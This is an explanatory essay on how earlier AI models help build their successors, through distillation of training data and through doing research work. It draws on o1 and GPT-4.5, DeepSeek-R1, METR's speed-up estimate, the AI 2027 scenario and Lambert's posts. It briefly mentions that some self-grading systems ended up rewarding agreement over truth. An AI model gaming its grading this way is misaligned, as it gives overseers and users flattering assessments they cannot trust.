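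In August 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI was using a reasoning model called Strawberry to generate training data for its next flagship, Orion. OpenAI later released Strawberry as o1 and, in February 2025, Orion as GPT-4.5. It didn't confirm that o1 had written data for GPT-4.5. But in the GPT-4.5 system card, OpenAI described new techniques for training larger models with data derived from smaller ones, and credited them with improving GPT-4.5's conversation and grasp of nuance.

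If GPT-4.5's training data included o1's reasoning, that didn't make it a reasoning model. It scored 36.7% on AIME 2024, less than half of o1's 79.2%. The Information's report could still be right, because DeepSeek-V3 certainly learned from an early R1 and scored only 39.2% on the same test. GPT-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 both answered without the very long reasoning that o1 and R1 used.

### Research work as a separate channel

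A model can also help build its successor by doing some of the research, without supplying any training data. In February 2026, OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". Landymore points out in *OpenAI's Latest AI Was Created Using "Itself," Company Claims* that this meant something fairly modest. The Codex team had used early versions to debug the training run, manage deployment and diagnose test results. None of that is distillation, because a repaired training run benefits the new model even if it isn't trained on any of the earlier model's output.

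By the end of the year, this channel had grown a lot. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that prerelease versions helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

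Anthropic made Claude less effective at helping outsiders with tasks such as building pretraining pipelines. In the system card for Fable 5, quoted in Willison (2026), *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Anthropic attributes this decision to "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development".

The best available estimate of the size of this effect comes from METR, an independent evaluator. Mowshowitz reports that in November 2026 METR estimated that AI research inside Anthropic had sped up by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had said that it did not see a sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI, and that the model was not close to replacing its research staff, especially senior staff. Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic reaching the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 so soon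 after METR estimated a speed-up that was close to a doubling and might be well above it.

It is tempting to turn 1.9 into a share of progress, then look for a similar share for training data and add the two. That would be a mistake if the effects multiply. Suppose that learning from earlier models' outputs makes progress 1.5 times as fast (an invented figure, since nobody has measured it) and research help makes it 1.9 times as fast:

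| What earlier models contribute | Progress in a year |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 |
| Training data only | 1.50 |
| Research work only | 1.90 |
| Both | 2.85 |

Removing the research work would reduce progress from 2.85 to 1.50 (a 47% loss), and removing the training data would reduce it to 1.90 (a 33% loss). Removing both would reduce it by 65%, less than the 80% sum of the separate losses, because each of those includes some of the benefit of combining the two. By the same test, computing power would account for 100% of progress, since there would be none without it. So we can say how much progress comes from something only if we specify what would replace it.

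The two channels are also hard to separate in practice because a company may use the same model for both. For example, a model may write code for filtering web pages, which is research work, and also write problems for RL, which are training material.

### Rival accounts of what drives progress

The forecast *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known account in which the loop is a main source of progress. In it, a fictional company uses far more computation to get good answers from its model, letting it think longer and running many copies in parallel. The company then trains a new model to reach the same results faster, and repeats the process. This is Christiano's iterated distillation and amplification, and *AI 2027* cites AlphaGo as the precedent. In January 2025, the writer Gwern similarly argued that the main use of a model like o1 is to produce training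 data for the next one, since each problem it solves can become an example with the dead ends removed.

*AI 2027* assumes that the loop first works on tasks with checkable answers, then spreads to other work once models can judge the quality of that work. The second step is doubtful. DeepSeekMath-V2 achieved it for written proofs with the help of expert scores, but several of the systems that graded themselves without outside help ended up rewarding agreement instead of truth. Progress in the scenario also depends on enormous data centres and on thousands of automated researchers, who discover the methods that make the loop work so well.

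Others give most of the credit to computing power, better base models and RL. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, a SemiAnalysis report, Patel and AJ (2025) say RL is the reason for the recent progress of reasoning models. They consider good tasks and environments (the simulated settings in which a model acts and gets feedback) scarce. They point to Qwen3, whose first RL stage used fewer than 4,000 problems. Each had to be new to the model and very challenging but still within its reach, so finding them took a lot of filtering and repeated sampling. AI companies were also hiring PhDs to write problems and grading rubrics.

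OpenAI's explanation is closest to this account. Its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement credits the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" and does not mention distillation. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, the company trained it on more than 100,000 processors. However, a launch announcement is weak evidence about causes, and "reinforcement learning" could include a good deal of learning from earlier models.

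Patel and AJ describe a feedback loop inside RL. A model that reasons better is also better at grading answers against a rubric, so better RL produces better judges for the next round. The new model still depends on the old one, although this isn't distillation in the strict sense.

Amodei describes new ideas as "compute multipliers" in a passage Willison quotes. A multiplier of 2 lets a company get a score of 40% on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million, or 60% for $50 million instead of $100 million. If distillation is such a multiplier, a company can use the saving to sell a cheaper model, or it can still spend the full $100 million and get a model that would previously have cost $200 million. In the second case, distillation contributes to the frontier even if it only lowers costs.

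On a more modest view, distillation preserves and combines improvements made elsewhere. Upstage explains its merging recipe this way, and DeepSeek-V4's merging stage fits this description too. Without merging, a company would have a dozen good models instead of a single product, but merging adds little to what the best specialist can do.

Part of this disagreement is about how to assign credit, and DeepSeek-R1 can support either side. V3-Base scored 15.6% on AIME and the finished R1 scored 79.8%, a gain of 64.2 points. Dev3, the checkpoint just before R1's final RL, was trained from the same base by imitation alone and scored 78.1%, so imitation supplied 97% of the gain if we count the training that R1's weights went through. But R1-Zero had already reached 77.9% from the same base by RL, and its traces started the process that led to Dev3. If we instead count where the ability originated,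 RL supplied 97% of the gain.

It is still disputed whether the next round of RL gets further because the model has learned from the last one. AlphaProof is good evidence that it does in formal mathematics, but the public evidence for the leading general-purpose models is much weaker.

### Does distillation matter less as RL grows?

Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (2026) that distillation is becoming less important. The post is about open developers who learn from other companies' models. It replies to the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who had written that distillation now takes place during RL and is becoming more important.

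Lambert doubts that Chinese developers use models such as Claude Fable as teachers in RL, because it would cost too much and because grading during RL is messy. Anthropic has said that DeepSeek and others used its models in something resembling an RL pipeline, but Lambert notes that they used very few samples. In his account, developers mainly use distillation to get reasoning started in mid-training and SFT, with around a million prompts and good answers to them. They then spend a long time generating and filtering more data before running extensive RL. Distillation helps most when a developer enters a new field, such as the physics problems in the CritPt benchmark, where American companies are far ahead.

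Distillation can add as much as before and still account for a smaller share of the gain from post-training, because the total gain has grown. If SFT on a teacher's answers once added 30 points and RL added 10, distillation supplied three-quarters of the gain. If SFT still adds 30 points but RL now adds 60, distillation supplies a third.

Lambert also observes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. The developers of the leading fully open reasoning datasets have struggled to update their recipes to use the strongest models, and a smaller, less obvious model often works better. This agrees with the experiments in which the most useful teacher's reasoning was only somewhat beyond the student's.

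The argument applies only partly to a company that distils from its own models. RL gives such a company more to distil, since each specialist model it trains is a possible teacher, and Lambert notes that post-training increasingly depends on combining several teachers. As RL grows, imitation of outside models may well shrink as a share of the total while distillation between a company's own checkpoints increases.

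### Followers that learn from the leader

There is no clear case of a company overtaking the leader by training on its outputs, though one should have appeared by now if imitation alone could push a model past its teacher. Phi-4 beat its teacher GPT-4o on some tests, but OpenAI already had a stronger model, o1. DeepSeek-R1, whose base model had been trained on some OpenAI answers from the web, roughly matched o1 in January 2025. But OpenAI had announced o3 a month earlier, with a score of 96.7% on AIME 2024, and most of R1's reasoning ability came from reinforcement learning rather than imitation.

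The gap has also lasted. In January 2025, Amodei estimated that DeepSeek-V3 came close to American models 7 to 10 months older, The Decoder reports. According to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models at the start of December 2026. The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, were still some months behind the best closed ones. Not all of their progress comes from copying. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no influence on Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, given the timing.

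Timing explains some of the lag. Suppose a follower needs six months after a leader's release to produce a model exactly as good. The leader has spent those six months on its next model, so a follower that only copies stays six months behind. To overtake the leader, it has to add its own improvements faster than the leader does.

The persistent gap is consistent with the view that imitation alone doesn't advance the frontier, but it could have other causes. Followers usually have less computing power than leaders, and they mostly get the teacher's text without its probabilities. A company in OpenAI's position has neither handicap, but it has no stronger teacher to copy. Ideas and data also flow in both directions, since OpenAI used other companies' models to write some of GPT-6 Astra's training data.

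### A comparison that would settle the question

A company could measure how much its earlier models' outputs contribute by training one model with them and one without. Both models would start from the same human-written text, have the same size and use the same amount of compute. One would also get text, traces and probabilities from earlier models during pretraining, mid-training and SFT. The other would get an equal quantity of the best human-written material available, so that extra data couldn't explain a difference in results. Both would then go through the same RL, with the same tasks and verifiers.

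The company would need to compare the two models at several points during RL, because a head start can disappear. If the second model eventually caught up, the outputs of earlier models had saved time and money. If it levelled off at a lower score, those outputs had raised the level of performance the company could reach. Scoring both models on a single attempt and on many attempts at each problem would help to distinguish new abilities from greater reliability.

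Anyone measuring the loop's benefit must also decide whether to count the computation used to train the earlier models. A company that already owns those models can leave it out, because it would want to know whether reusing them helps from now on. To find out whether the loop beats one long run of RL from scratch, the company would have to give the run from scratch additional computation equal to what went into the teachers.

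Such an experiment would mean training a leading model twice, and a smaller version might mislead, as Microsoft AI found when its ranking of two data mixtures reversed partway through a large run. It would also be hard to find recent human-written text with no model output in it. The published experiments each cover part of the design:

| Experiment | With earlier models' outputs | Without | What prevents a clean comparison |
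|---|---|---|---|
| Akter and colleagues: average of eight benchmarks after the same RL | 56.66 | 37.92 | RL was short, and stronger models wrote many of the traces |
| DeepSeek: 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME 2024 | 72.6% | 47.0% | The teacher was about 20 times larger |
| DeepSeek: R1 and R1-Zero on AIME 2024 | 79.8% | 77.9% | Rewards, answer limits and other data also changed |
| Ma and colleagues: share of specialists' gains kept | 94% | 88% | Excludes the RL that produced the specialists |

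The advantage is large in the top two rows, where the student could learn from a stronger model, and small in the bottom two, where teacher and student were the same size. A company at the frontier is closer to the second situation. R1 also did worse than R1-Zero on CNMO and GPQA Diamond, so even the small advantage depends on the choice of test. However, neither same-size experiment ran for several generations, which is when the benefit of a loop ought to appear.

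Microsoft AI's MAI-Thinking-1, which was trained without earlier models' text before RL, comes closest to providing the missing half of the experiment at a realistic scale. Its scores show how far a developer can get without that text. But Microsoft AI doesn't report a comparison model that learned from an earlier model's traces before the same RL, so we can't tell how much those traces might have helped.
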